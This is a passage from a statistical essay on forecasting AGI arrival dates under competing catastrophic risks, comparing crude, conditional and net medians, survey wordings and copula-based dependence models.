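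An experimenter could randomly choose half of the million planets imagined earlier and protect them from catastrophe in a specified way. The AGI arrival dates on those planets would give the net distribution for that method of protection. But the experimenter would still not know when AGI would have arrived on each unprotected planet where catastrophe came first.

There may be no fact about when AGI would have arrived, even if we specify how the catastrophe is averted. If progress depends on chance, for example on which student joins which laboratory, the world with the dismissed alarm could continue in many ways from the same moment in 2050. AGI might follow in 2051 in some of them and in 2060 in others. There would then be a fact about the chances of each date but not about the date itself. This makes little difference to a forecaster, who was going to give probabilities anyway, and the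 Peterson bounds apply to averages of these chances just as they do to fixed dates.

Someone can ask whether AGI was possible at all without saying how the war might have been avoided. If a law of nature rules AGI out, it does so in the world with the false alarm, the world with the treaty and the world with the dominant state. The never-share, however, depends on how the war is avoided, because a treaty that cut funding for AI research could raise it.

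## What does "assuming no catastrophe" ask a forecaster to do?

Surveys often tell forecasters to assume that no catastrophe gets in the way of AGI, but they rarely specify how the world avoids the catastrophe. The instruction doesn't even make clear whether a forecaster should drop the futures in which a catastrophe comes first, or keep them and imagine each one without its catastrophe. If she overlooks the instruction, she will do neither. Her answer depends on which of these happens.

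- The *crude question*: when will AGI arrive, with all risks operating? Its answer is the crude probability.
- The *conditional question*: when will AGI arrive, given that it comes first? Its answer is P(A ≤ t | A < C), which is the crude probability divided by the chance that AGI ever comes first.
- The *net question*: when would AGI arrive if nothing could cut the research short? Its answer is the net probability.

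### Alice's three medians

Scott Garrabrant's *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018) objects to asking for the date of AGI "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first". In his example, a forecaster called Alice thinks that in a world without other catastrophes, AGI would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same of an extinction-level nuclear war in a world without AGI. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

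Alice's net median is 50 years. To find the crude median, note that if AGI is due in year u, it beats the war with probability 1 − u/100. Therefore

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1/100)(1 − u/100) du = t/100 − t²/20,000.

This reaches 50% only at t = 100, because the war is as likely to come first as AGI is, so her crude median is 100 years. Dividing F by the 50% chance that AGI comes first gives 1 − (1 − t/100)², which reaches 50% at her conditional median of 29.3 years.

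Garrabrant gives 33 years as the conditional median, but 33.3 is the mean of that distribution. The error does not affect his argument. AGI due in year 10 arrives before the war nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for AGI due in year 90. Excluding the futures in which war comes first therefore removes mostly late AGI dates.

The next table compares Alice with the running example and with a version of that example with a hazard of catastrophe of only 0.1% a year. The net medians assume that the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent.

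| Question | Alice | Hazards of 3% and 1% | Hazards of 3% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 years | 27.5 years | 23.5 years |
| Conditional | 29.3 years | 17.3 years | 22.4 years |
| Net | 50 years | 23.1 years | 23.1 years |

The wording hardly matters to someone who thinks a catastrophe before AGI is very unlikely, because the three medians are then about a year apart. It matters a lot to someone like Alice, who gives the war an even chance of coming first.

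For any record, the conditional median is never later than the median of the independent equivalent. Conditioning multiplies the chance of each AGI date in the independent equivalent by the chance that the invented catastrophe date comes after it, which never rises with time. The conditional median can even be earlier than any net median consistent with the record. Suppose AGI's hazard is always 3% a year, while catastrophe's is zero for twenty years and 3% a year after that. The Peterson bounds put the net median between 21.6 and 23.3 years, but the conditional median is 15.0 years. Catastrophes after year twenty remove many of the later AGI dates, so the early dates make up a larger share of those left.

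The answer to the conditional question also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks it is that AGI is impossible. If she puts that chance at 90% and otherwise accepts the hazards of the running example, her conditional median is 17.3 years, the same as for someone with no such doubts, because the condition excludes every future without AGI.

When a question fixes the year, a forecaster can easily slip into a second version of conditioning. Asked for the chance of AGI by 2050 assuming no catastrophe, she may drop only the futures in which a catastrophe happens before AGI and by 2050. She keeps those in which neither event has happened by then, even if a catastrophe follows in 2060. On this reading, Alice's median is 42.3 years and the running example's is 21.2 years.

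### Garrabrant's resampling procedure

Garrabrant suspected that most people imagine a world where other collapses cannot happen instead of conditioning on no catastrophe, and he thought that world was more useful to discuss. He therefore looked for an instruction that would get everyone to imagine it. His procedure starts from the forecaster's own distribution over futures.

1. Draw a future at random. If AGI comes first in it, write down the date of AGI and stop.
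2. If a catastrophe comes first, at date t, draw another future, but only from those in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe happens before t.
3. If the new future also ends in a catastrophe, change t to the date of that catastrophe and draw again in the same way. Go on until a future ends with AGI.

Suppose a forecaster, Alice, draws a future with a war in year 30. She draws again from the futures still open in year 30 and gets a war in year 62. She then draws from the futures still open in year 62, gets AGI in year 80, and writes down 80. She repeats this many times and reports the median of the dates she wrote down. Ordinary conditioning differs only in that she would discard the first future and draw again without restriction, so the new future might have AGI in year 12.

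To see what the procedure returns in general, follow one run as a clock moves forward. At every date u before the run ends, it holds a future that is still open at u, and that future is a random draw from all the futures open at u. In the next short stretch du, AGI arrives in it with probability α(u) du, where α is AGI's cause-specific hazard. A catastrophe in that stretch changes which future the run holds, but the clock does not go back, and the replacement is again a random draw from the open futures. So only AGI can end a run, and it does so at the rate α(u). The date written down is later than t with probability

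exp(−∫₀ᵗ α(u) du),

which is the survival curve of the independent equivalent.

We can check this by counting catastrophes in the running example. The chance that a run has exactly k catastrophes and no AGI by year t is exp(−0.04t)(0.01t)ᵏ/k!. Summing over all k gives the chance of no AGI by year t, which is exp(−0.04t) exp(0.01t) = exp(−0.03t). The median is therefore 23.1 years, as expected.

For Alice, α(t) is 1/(100 − t), so the chance of no AGI by year t is 1 − t/100, and the procedure recovers her median of 50 years, but only because she began with independent dates. Beth, a second forecaster, has the same crude probabilities but thinks that AGI would never have come in the futures that end in war. She therefore expects undisturbed research to produce AGI in only half of all futures, and the chance reaches 50% in year 100. Her net median is 100 years, but the procedure gives 50. It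 also gives 50 for a forecaster with the same crude probabilities who thinks that every war breaks out over an AGI project days from completion, though her net median is about 29 years.

The procedure cannot do better because it uses only the crude probabilities. Each future it draws stops at its first event, so a future with a war in year 30 contains no information about what AI research would have achieved in year 31. The procedure fills that gap with the average prospects of futures in which no event had happened by year 30, whether or not the forecaster thinks those are a fair substitute.

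One reader of the post suggested weighting each future by the inverse of the probability of nuclear war before the date of AGI in it. As worded, this fails for Alice, because that probability goes to zero for the earliest dates, so their weights grow without limit and the total is infinite. The suggestion works for her if the weight is the inverse of the probability of *no* war by that date. AGI in year 90 then counts ten times, because there is only a one in ten chance of no war by then, and Alice's distribution becomes uniform again. This is another way to calculate the independent equivalent, so it too gives Beth the wrong answer.

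### Dependence and the sudden jump

Several readers doubted that the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent. One pointed out that military conflict raises the risk of nuclear war and also drives the development of computers. For example, the early computer ENIAC calculated artillery tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons. A drought made worse by climate change could lead to a war that brings both AGI and catastrophe closer. This reader disliked Garrabrant's replacement question as much as the original.

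If wars do speed up AI research, the procedure gives a date that is too late. For example, in the earlier account with an average wait of 16.7 years after a catastrophe, the net median is 21.3 years, but the procedure still gives 23.1.

Another reader observed that the procedure recovers the distribution Alice had before she added nuclear war to her model, but found it unclear what the procedure measures when the processes behind the two events are correlated. The derivation above shows that it measures how fast AGI arrives among open futures, added up over time. This equals the forecaster's own net distribution only if she thinks closed futures had the same prospects. The reader proposed asking what the forecaster would predict about AGI if she removed the other considerations from her model. This leaves more to her judgement, but it lets Beth answer 100.

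Another objection concerns the line between a setback and a catastrophe. The reader who raised it imagined predicting when a human will first set foot on another planet, and then making a possible disaster steadily worse. The predicted date gets later as the disaster gets worse, until the disaster counts as a catastrophe. Assuming no catastrophe then excludes the futures in which it happens, and the predicted date suddenly becomes much earlier.

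The same thing happens with AGI. Suppose it will arrive in exactly 50 years unless a war delays it, and that such a war has a 40% chance of happening. If the delay is 10 years, the average date is 54 years away. A delay of 100 years makes it 90, and a delay of 1,000 years makes it 450. If the war would end AI research for good, and the forecaster leaves out the futures with a war, the average falls back to 50.

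The net question has the same jump as the conditional question, although the reply was aimed at conditioning. A war that delays AGI by 1,000 years is not a catastrophe, so the delay counts in the net date. A war that ends the research is a catastrophe, so the net date is when AGI would have arrived without it. The average is again 450 years if the war delays AGI and 50 if it ends the research. The crude question has no such jump, because the chance of AGI within 200 years is 60% whether the delay is 1,000 years or permanent.

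Other readers disagreed about how much the wording matters. One strongly suspected that respondents already do something close to Garrabrant's procedure, so rewording the question would hardly change the results. Another thought that some respondents leave disasters out because they don't come to mind, while more pedantic ones adjust for them, so a question that doesn't mention disasters gets a mixture of answers. Neither offered data, but asking respondents to think aloud would provide some. Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, writes in her *FAQ* on their method that the team already tests its questions this way.

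### Conditions in the older surveys

The wording of survey questions varies more than summaries of the results suggest. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report their 2012–2013 survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and quote several earlier ones. The next table compares the questions from these surveys with the two about human-level AI that AI Impacts asked in 2023. The last column lists the possibilities that remain when a respondent gives 50% for some year.

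| Survey | Condition in the question | Nearest reading | What the other 50% can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | None | Crude | Later arrival, "never", catastrophe first |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | Net or conditional | Later arrival, and "never" if net |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Net or conditional | Later arrival, and "never" if net |
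| AI Impacts, all tasks, 2023 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Net or conditional | Later arrival, and "never" if net |
| AI Impacts, all occupations, 2023 | None | Crude | Later arrival, "never", catastrophe first |

At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty (41%) chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never". The question set no conditions, such as the absence of a catastrophe, so someone who expected a nuclear war to end the research could reasonably have chosen "never", as could someone who thought such machines were impossible. Most people who chose "never" probably thought they were impossible, but we can't tell from their answers.

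Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The net question is the more natural reading, because the phrase describes a world without disruption rather than a way to select the futures that avoid it. A respondent trained in probability might still take "assume" as an instruction to condition on there being no disruption.

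The sentence also has no end date. A respondent who applied it to the time after machine intelligence arrives would have to exclude futures in which the machines themselves halt human science. Respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome if such machines come to exist, so these futures are not negligible. Read this way, the condition would discard some early arrivals that it was surely never meant to exclude.

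Müller and Bostrom's question ruled out any "major negative disruption", while Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier survey ruled out only a global catastrophe that halts progress. A war that only delayed research could be a major disruption without halting progress for good. Müller and Bostrom's question should therefore get earlier dates, and it did, with a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance, against 2050 in the earlier survey. But only 35 people answered the earlier survey, and the two groups were different, so the gap may have had nothing to do with the wording.

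### What a tick in the "never" box means

Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of choosing a year, which makes their survey unusually informative about the never-share. Of 170 respondents, two ticked it for the 10% chance, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Ticking it for 90% means the respondent thinks the probability of machine intelligence will never reach 90%, however long undisturbed research continues. On the net reading, 16.5% of respondents therefore gave "never" a probability of more than 10%, 4.1% gave it more than 50%, and 1.2% gave it more than 90%.

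Answers to another question in the same survey cast doubt on these figures. Respondents were given a list of research approaches and asked which might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and 17.8%, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that literally should also have ticked "never" for the 10% chance, but only two people did. Some may have misread the list, and others may have picked a year because the form made it easy.

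The published medians leave out the people who ticked the box. The summary of the survey reports 2075 as the experts' median estimate for the 90% chance. If all 170 people answered, that is the median of the 142 who named a year. The other 28 ticked the box, which counts as later than any year. The median for all 170 is therefore the year by which about 60% of the 142 answers fall, and it must be 2075 or later. The median for the 50% chance would hardly move, because only seven people ticked the box there.

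### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts asked two questions about human-level AI and used the same condition as Müller and Bostrom in only one of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance by 2047 for the question about every task, which included the condition, and a 50% chance by 2116 for the question about every occupation, which did not. The survey team mentions expected disruptions to science as one conceivable cause of the gap, along with the fact that people had to consider specific occupations first.

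The team's published figures allow a rough test of that explanation. Suppose the two questions describe the same event and their answers differ only because of the condition. For the question about tasks, the survey found a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant hazard of 2.9% a year from 2023 fits both figures and gives a chance of about 33% by 2037. For the question about occupations, the chance by 2037 was only 10%. In any future without a major disruption before 2037, the two questions have the same answer for that year, so the chance of a disruption by then would have to be at least about 23%.

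Respondents would have to expect such a disruption within 14 years with a probability of at least 23%, and even that is enough only if every disruption happens in a future where the machines would otherwise have arrived by 2037. If disruptions were independent of AI progress, their hazard would have to be about 25% a year, even if each one ended the research for good. Hardly anyone can believe the hazard is that high. The condition may explain a little of the gap between 2047 and 2116, but something else must explain most of it.

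The team also asked the questions in two forms. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chances for fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first form and 34 years away in the second. In the running example, the crude, conditional and net medians span about 10 years, so the form of the question can shift a forecaster's answer by more than that, even if the forecaster has chosen carefully among those readings.

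However respondents read the condition, the analysis leaves no room for the possibility that machines will never do every task. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible formula for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution approaches 100% over time. A respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task has no year to give for the 90% point. If she gives low chances for fixed years instead, the fitted curve turns her 30% into very late arrival. The published forecast therefore treats all the probability after 2047 as eventual arrival, although some respondents presumably thought it might never happen.

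The questions are also about what is feasible, and respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. If governments banned AGI one step before completion, when a laboratory could plainly have finished it, the survey's event would arguably have happened. Under the running example's definitions of A and C, however, the ban would be a competing event that came first.

AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, with 50% dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Grace writes that the team has used almost entirely identical questions every year, so the condition of no disruptions very probably still applies to the 2042 date and not to the 2098 one. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reported both dates without mentioning the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, also omits it when giving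 an earlier round's 50% date of 2047. Readers of either would take a forecast that assumes no disruptions for an unconditional one.

### Fixed dates, two-step questions and maximum speed

Some questions give a date but no condition. The same review describes one put to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in 2025, about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. As the review reports it, the question is crude, because the doubters' other 70% can cover AI that is too weak, a catastrophe before 2040, or even mathematicians solving all the remaining problems first. Weak AI surely accounts for most of it, but two experts who both gave 30% could disagree about how likely each of these outcomes is.

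A survey can separate some of these possibilities by asking first for the chance that AGI arrives within 75 years, then for the median date if it does. With the hazards of the running example, a forecaster who interprets the question as crude answers 71% and 16.1 years. The other 29% is made up of a 24% chance that catastrophe comes first and a 5% chance that neither event happens within 75 years. A forecaster with the same hazards who interprets the question as net, and treats the two dates as independent, answers 89% and 19.8 years.

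Splitting the question makes it easier to notice that some probability lies outside the stated dates, but it also makes the headline date earlier. The crude forecaster's median is 27.5 years without the split and 16.1 years in the second step, so anyone who quotes the 16.1 years should also quote the 71%.

Some instructions also exclude more than catastrophes. Forecasters told to suppose that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible must exclude wars, but also treaties, safety pauses and shortages of money, which slow research even in futures without a catastrophe. Suppose that AGI's hazard is 5% a year at full speed and 3% as things are. The median at full speed is then 13.9 years, while the earliest median the Peterson bounds allow is 17.3 years. The full-speed median falls outside the bounds because full speed also changes the open futures, as the dominant state did in the example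 of the averted war.

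## What must a forecaster assume in order to give a date?

The crude probabilities in the running example are consistent with any net median from 17.3 to 27.5 years. To name one date in that range, a forecaster has to make a claim about how the dates of AGI and catastrophe are related. She can say that they are unrelated, specify how strongly they are related, or describe the causes that connect them. Unless she has evidence beyond the record of first events, the claim rests on her judgement, and others can evaluate it only if she states it.

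### Independence as a working assumption

Most analysts assume that the competing risks are independent. *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* describes this as the simple and common way to deal with the identification problem, and notes that popular methods such as Kaplan and Meier's depend on it. In the running example, this assumption gives AGI a median arrival time of 23.1 years.

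To assume independence, the forecaster must believe that the date of a catastrophe carries no information about when AGI would arrive without one. She can test whether she believes this. Suppose she had expected a war to end AI research around 2095 if AGI did not come first, and she now learns that the war would come in 2035. If the news would change her estimate of when AGI would arrive without the war, in either direction, she does not believe that the dates are independent.

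Many people would change it, because an early war might point to a nearly finished AI project, which would bring AGI's date forward, or to a badly governed world, which would push it back. If the two effects cancelled, 23.1 years would be a reasonable estimate even though the dates are dependent. But she would have to argue that they do cancel, which is harder than stating that she assumed independence.

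Only causes that a forecaster is uncertain about, such as how fast technology will advance or whether the great powers will stay at peace, can make the dates of AGI and catastrophe dependent in her forecast. Anything she already knows for certain is the same in every future she considers. For example, the present state of relations between the United States and China affects the hazard she assigns to each event but does not make their dates dependent.

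### Stating a degree of dependence

A forecaster who rejects independence can instead assume how strongly the dates are related and calculate the net probabilities from that. Ming Zheng and John Klein introduced this approach, now called the copula-graphic method, in *Estimates of marginal survival for dependent competing risks* (1995). According to Deresa, a statistician at KU Leuven, theirs was the first paper to work with a known copula, and their estimator generalises Kaplan and Meier's. The method works because competing-risks data are enough to determine the net distributions once the copula is known, as Zheng and Klein state in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (1996).

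A copula combines the two net curves into the chance that both dates lie beyond given points. If the dates are independent, it multiplies the two chances. The method runs this calculation backwards, from the combined chance to the separate curves.

For example, suppose AGI arrives on one of four planets, a catastrophe then strikes a second, AGI arrives on a third, and neither happens on the fourth. The share of planets still open, where neither event has happened, falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each event lowers its own net curve and leaves the other unchanged. The copula determines the size of each drop, because the two net curves, combined through the copula, must equal the share of planets still open.

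If the copula is multiplication, the first arrival lowers AGI's curve to 0.75. The catastrophe then lowers its own curve to 0.667, since 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.5. The next arrival lowers AGI's curve to 0.375, since 0.375 × 0.667 = 0.25. The Kaplan-Meier estimator also gives 0.375. For the same four planets, the final figure would be lower with a copula that links early AGI with early catastrophe, and higher with one that links early AGI with late catastrophe.

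To apply the method to the running example, write N(t) for the net chance that AGI has not arrived by year t, and R(t) for the same chance for catastrophe. The Clayton copula, a standard choice, combines them as

P(A > a and C > c) = [N(a)^(−θ) + R(c)^(−θ) − 1]^(−1/θ).

The number θ states the strength of the dependence. As θ approaches zero, the formula turns into multiplication. Positive values link early AGI with early catastrophe, and negative values, down to −1, link early AGI with late catastrophe. (If θ is negative and the bracket falls below zero, the probability is zero.)

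Applying Tsiatis's Theorem 1 to this formula gives

F′(t) = S(t)^(1+θ) × N(t)^(−θ−1) × (−N′(t)).

In the running example, S(t) is exp(−0.04t) and F′(t) is 0.03 exp(−0.04t). Rearranging, we find that N(t)^(−θ) grows at the rate 0.03θ exp(0.04θt). Since N(0) is 1, adding up this growth from year 0 gives

N(t) = [0.25 + 0.75 exp(0.04θt)]^(−1/θ).

### A table that a forecaster could publish

θ is hard to interpret directly, so statisticians usually convert it into Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. For the Clayton copula, tau is θ/(θ + 2). If tau is 0.5 and we draw two histories at random, the one with the earlier AGI date also has the earlier catastrophe date three times out of four. If tau is 0, this happens half the time, as it does when the dates are independent.

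The same copula determines how long AGI would have taken to arrive after a catastrophe. In the running example, this wait has the same distribution whatever year the catastrophe happens.

| Kendall's tau | Median wait for AGI after a catastrophe | Net median for AGI | Net chance of AGI within 50 years | Never-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | never | 27.5 years | 64.8% | 25% |
| −1/3 | 54.9 years | 24.8 years | 72.3% | 6% |
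| 0 | 23.1 years | 23.1 years | 77.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7.2 years | 20.1 years | 84.4% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 18.2 years | 86.0% | 0% |
| 1 (limit) | none | 17.3 years | 86.5% | 0% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes of the Peterson bounds. A forecaster could publish this table beside her crude probabilities, mark the row she believes and give her reasons. Someone who accepts her hazards but disagrees about wars and AI projects could then read off a different date without redoing the forecast.

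The column of waits can help a forecaster choose a row. She can imagine a war that ends AI research in year 20 and estimate how much longer AGI would have taken without the war. If her median estimate is about seven years, she belongs in the row for 0.5, and if it is 50 years or more, she belongs near −1/3.

She should also check what her row implies about catastrophe, since the copula determines the date of catastrophe too. *Properties of the marginal survival functions for dependent censored data* gives general formulas for the distributions of both dates, for the family of copulas that includes Clayton's. With independent dates, the net median for catastrophe in the running example is 69 years. With a tau of 0.5 it is 32 years, so if she chooses that row, she must believe that a world unable to build AGI would have an even chance of ending its research for good within 32 years. With a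 tau of −1/3, a catastrophe would never come in 56% of histories. If she finds her row's implication absurd, she has chosen the wrong row or the wrong hazards.

Being unsure which row applies gives a different forecast from assuming independence. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to −1/3 and 0.5 because she cannot tell whether shared causes or peace will dominate. Averaging the two curves gives a median of 22.1 years and about a 3% chance that AGI never arrives. Assuming independence would have given a median of 23.1 years and no chance that it never arrives.

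### What the table leaves open

A forecaster who uses a Clayton copula assumes that the dependence between the date of AGI and the date of catastrophe is equally strong at every date. Just after a catastrophe, AGI's hazard in the histories it has closed is (1 + θ) times its hazard in those still open, whether the catastrophe comes in year 5 or year 80. With a tau of 0.5, the hazard triples from 3% a year to 9%. With a tau of −1/3, it halves to 1.5% and then falls towards zero. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, early wars were about territory and only later ones were about AI.

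The choice of copula family also matters. The Clayton copula ties the latest dates together most tightly, while the Gumbel copula, another standard choice, ties the earliest dates together most tightly. With a tau of 0.5 in the running example, the Gumbel copula gives AGI a constant net hazard of 3.46% a year. The median arrival time is almost the same under both copulas, at 20.0 years for Gumbel and 20.1 for Clayton, but the gap in years is larger at late percentiles. AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within 46.5 years under Gumbel and within 43.7 under Clayton. Its chance of arriving within 50 years is 82.3% under Gumbel and 84.4% under Clayton.

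In the running example, the median falls between 21.3 and 24.7 years under Slud and Rubinstein's range, which lets the hazard after a catastrophe be anywhere from half to twice the hazard in open histories. Clayton copulas in which the hazard doubles or halves just after a catastrophe give medians of 21.2 and 24.8 years. This close agreement is reassuring because the two methods describe the later years after a catastrophe quite differently.

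Slud and Rubinstein's late limit has a never-share of zero and Clayton's has 6%, although the medians are 0.1 years apart. One of the accounts in the earlier table of never-shares combines a share of 10% with a median of 24.3 years. The last column of the Clayton table therefore depends heavily on the shape of the formula. A forecaster with views on whether AGI is possible should state her never-share separately rather than let it follow from her choice of tau.

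### Shared causes

A single number such as tau measures how closely the dates are related but doesn't explain the relationship. A model of shared causes gives the reasons for it, which other people may find easier to dispute than the number.

In Langberg and colleagues' example, each individual's pace multiplied both hazards. The pace of technology could likewise multiply the hazards of AGI and catastrophe. If that pace averages 1 and follows a gamma distribution with variance θ, the two dates have the Clayton copula with parameter θ. The forecaster can therefore choose a row of the table by assuming a variance for the pace.

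Suppose a history at the 90th percentile of speed runs about four times as fast as one at the 10th. Then θ is 0.25, tau is only 0.11, and the median moves from 23.1 years to 22.5. To justify a tau of 0.5 this way, the forecaster would have to assume that the faster history runs about 170 times as fast as the slower one, which is hard to believe.

Histories with fast technology end early, so the forecaster must also assume that both hazards rise over time at any given pace of technology. When θ is 0.25, they must rise by 1% a year to match the 3% and 1% in the record. The model would be wrong if faster technology also made civilisation safer, for example through better vaccines or better ways to verify arms treaties.

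Wealth and peace could work in the opposite direction, by speeding up AI research and delaying war. Suppose half of all histories are rich and peaceful, with yearly hazards of 3.8% for AGI and 0.2% for catastrophe, and the other half are troubled, with hazards of 2.2% and 1.8%. The hazards add up to 4% in both halves, so the open histories stay evenly divided and the record matches the running example. Nine in ten catastrophes happen in troubled histories, where AGI takes longer, and the net median is 23.7 years. If peaceful histories had no catastrophes and troubled ones had hazards of 2% for each event, with the total still 4% in both halves, the net median would still be only 24.1 years. This model would fail if military rivalry funded AI research and so brought AGI sooner in troubled histories than in peaceful ones.

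AGI's approach could also cause the catastrophe directly. A war over an AI project days from completion would closely resemble the single shock in the models of Gueye and colleagues. Suppose that half of all catastrophes are such wars and the other half are unrelated to AI.

| Assumed connection between the dates | Net median for AGI |
|---|---|
| Rich, peaceful histories and poor, troubled ones | 23.7 years |
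| None | 23.1 years |
| A pace of technology that varies about fourfold | 22.5 years |
| Half of catastrophes are wars over nearly finished AGI | 19.8 years |

A background cause moves the median by about half a year here, while a direct trigger moves it by more than three years. The two background causes have effects of about the same size in opposite directions, so a forecaster who believes in both could assume independence as a rough approximation. That approximation would not work for a forecaster who expects a war over AGI, because her estimate depends on how many catastrophes are such wars and how close the projects would be to completion. If such wars usually broke out a decade before completion, or over projects that were bound to fail, 19.8 years would be too early.

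### A forecast with the dependence set by hand

Few forecasters say how they think AGI and catastrophe are related. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are exceptions. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to be $25 an hour. The AI's cost includes any robot bodies it needs.

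They listed ten things that have to go right and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before it. They then did the same for 2100.

| What has to happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
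| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| *Product of the technical factors* | *1.1%* | *57%* |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| *Product of the derailment factors* | *0.38* | *0.72* |
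| **Transformative AGI** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The product of the technical factors resembles a net probability, and the bottom row resembles a crude one. The match is imperfect for 2043, because a war that delays AGI by five years counts as a derailment even though it does not end the research. The match is much closer for 2100, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a derailment matters over that span only if it leaves humanity durably unable to build transformative AGI or uninterested in it. Their forecast therefore implies a 16% probability, based entirely on judgement, that AGI would have arrived by 2100 but something stopped it for good.

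Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the chance of war as dependent on technical progress towards AGI. If they had thought the two were independent, they could have used ordinary forecasts of war. From published predictions and their own research, they leaned towards a chance of perhaps 30% that China would attack Taiwan and 10% that there would be a global war. They then raised the chance of severe war to 40% for worlds on track for transformative AGI. They argued that rival states would have more reason to strike because another country's AGI would threaten their exports and military standing, and that AI could also upset the balance of power. They thought three-quarters of such wars would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

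They also expected more regulation in those worlds, because people would fear for their jobs and governments would worry about security. They expected the risk of engineered pandemics to rise, but the risk of natural ones to fall, since better technology would help contain them. Most of these adjustments link early AGI with early trouble, as a positive tau does.

The adjustment for war hardly changes the forecast. If every global war in the unadjusted figures also involved Taiwan, the chance of severe war would have been 30% instead of 40%, and the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be 0.44% instead of 0.40%. If global war and war over Taiwan never overlapped, their risks would already add up to 40%, and there would have been no adjustment. Even without any derailments, the forecast would be only 1.1%, so it is low almost entirely because of the technical factors.

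### Does a late arrival leave time for a derailment?

One critic objected to the way the derailment factors combine with the technical ones. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the worlds where they are complete, they were probably finished just before the deadline. Little time would remain for a war or a pandemic to derail anything, so the chance of derailment should be far below 62%.

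Sanders replied that derailments happen before transformative AGI exists. Each factor is the chance of avoiding them in worlds that would otherwise have reached AGI by 2043. The condition therefore concerns the date AGI would have arrived without a derailment, and a later date leaves more time for a derailment to happen first.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reading. If the risk of derailment is constant, a 0.38 probability of avoiding it for 20 years means a risk of about 4.9% a year. Suppose AGI's date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the five years before 2043.

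- If derailments can strike only between the completion of the technical steps and the deadline, the chance of avoiding them is 89%, and the forecast rises to about 0.9%.
- If they can strike at any time from 2023 until AGI would have arrived, the chance is 43%, close to the published 0.38.

Sanders's reading is the coherent one, and it answers the objection about time. The critic also objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders justify higher risks of war and engineered pandemics by assuming that AGI already exists, even though the derailments in question come before AGI. They answer that AGI too expensive to transform the economy would probably exist well before cheap AGI. That is plausible, but it means the risk rises towards the end of the period, which a single figure for 20 years does not show.

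Other arguments in the exchange imply that derailment is less likely in worlds on track for AGI, the reverse of the published adjustment. Much of the estimated risk of war comes from Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The critic pointed out that Taiwan would matter much less if chip production had expanded enormously, as the fifth technical factor requires. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might be too tied to today's distribution of factories. Heavy regulation would also have slowed the algorithms and the hardware, so a world that made rapid progress on both is less likely to have been heavily regulated.

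The list is also one-sided because its extreme events can only delay AGI. The critic suggested three that could speed it up: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom in the field. These would raise the forecast to about 14% if each had a 5% chance, or about 3% if each had a 1% chance. The critic admitted that worlds off track for 2043 might miss the date by decades, so even an extreme event could not bring AGI by then. Sanders accepted that including such events was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

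### Progress since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew on evidence from 2023 and earlier, including robots that still struggled to walk, cars that could not yet drive themselves reliably, and a decade of failed attempts to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. Since then, progress on tasks that need only a computer has been fast. For example, GPT-5.2 achieved its score on hard programming problems earlier than expected.

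Such results are most relevant to the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for fast learning. Setting both to 100% raises the product of the technical factors from 1.1% to 4.4% and the forecast from 0.4% to 1.7%. The remaining pessimism is about cost, robots and production, and programming scores are weaker evidence about those.

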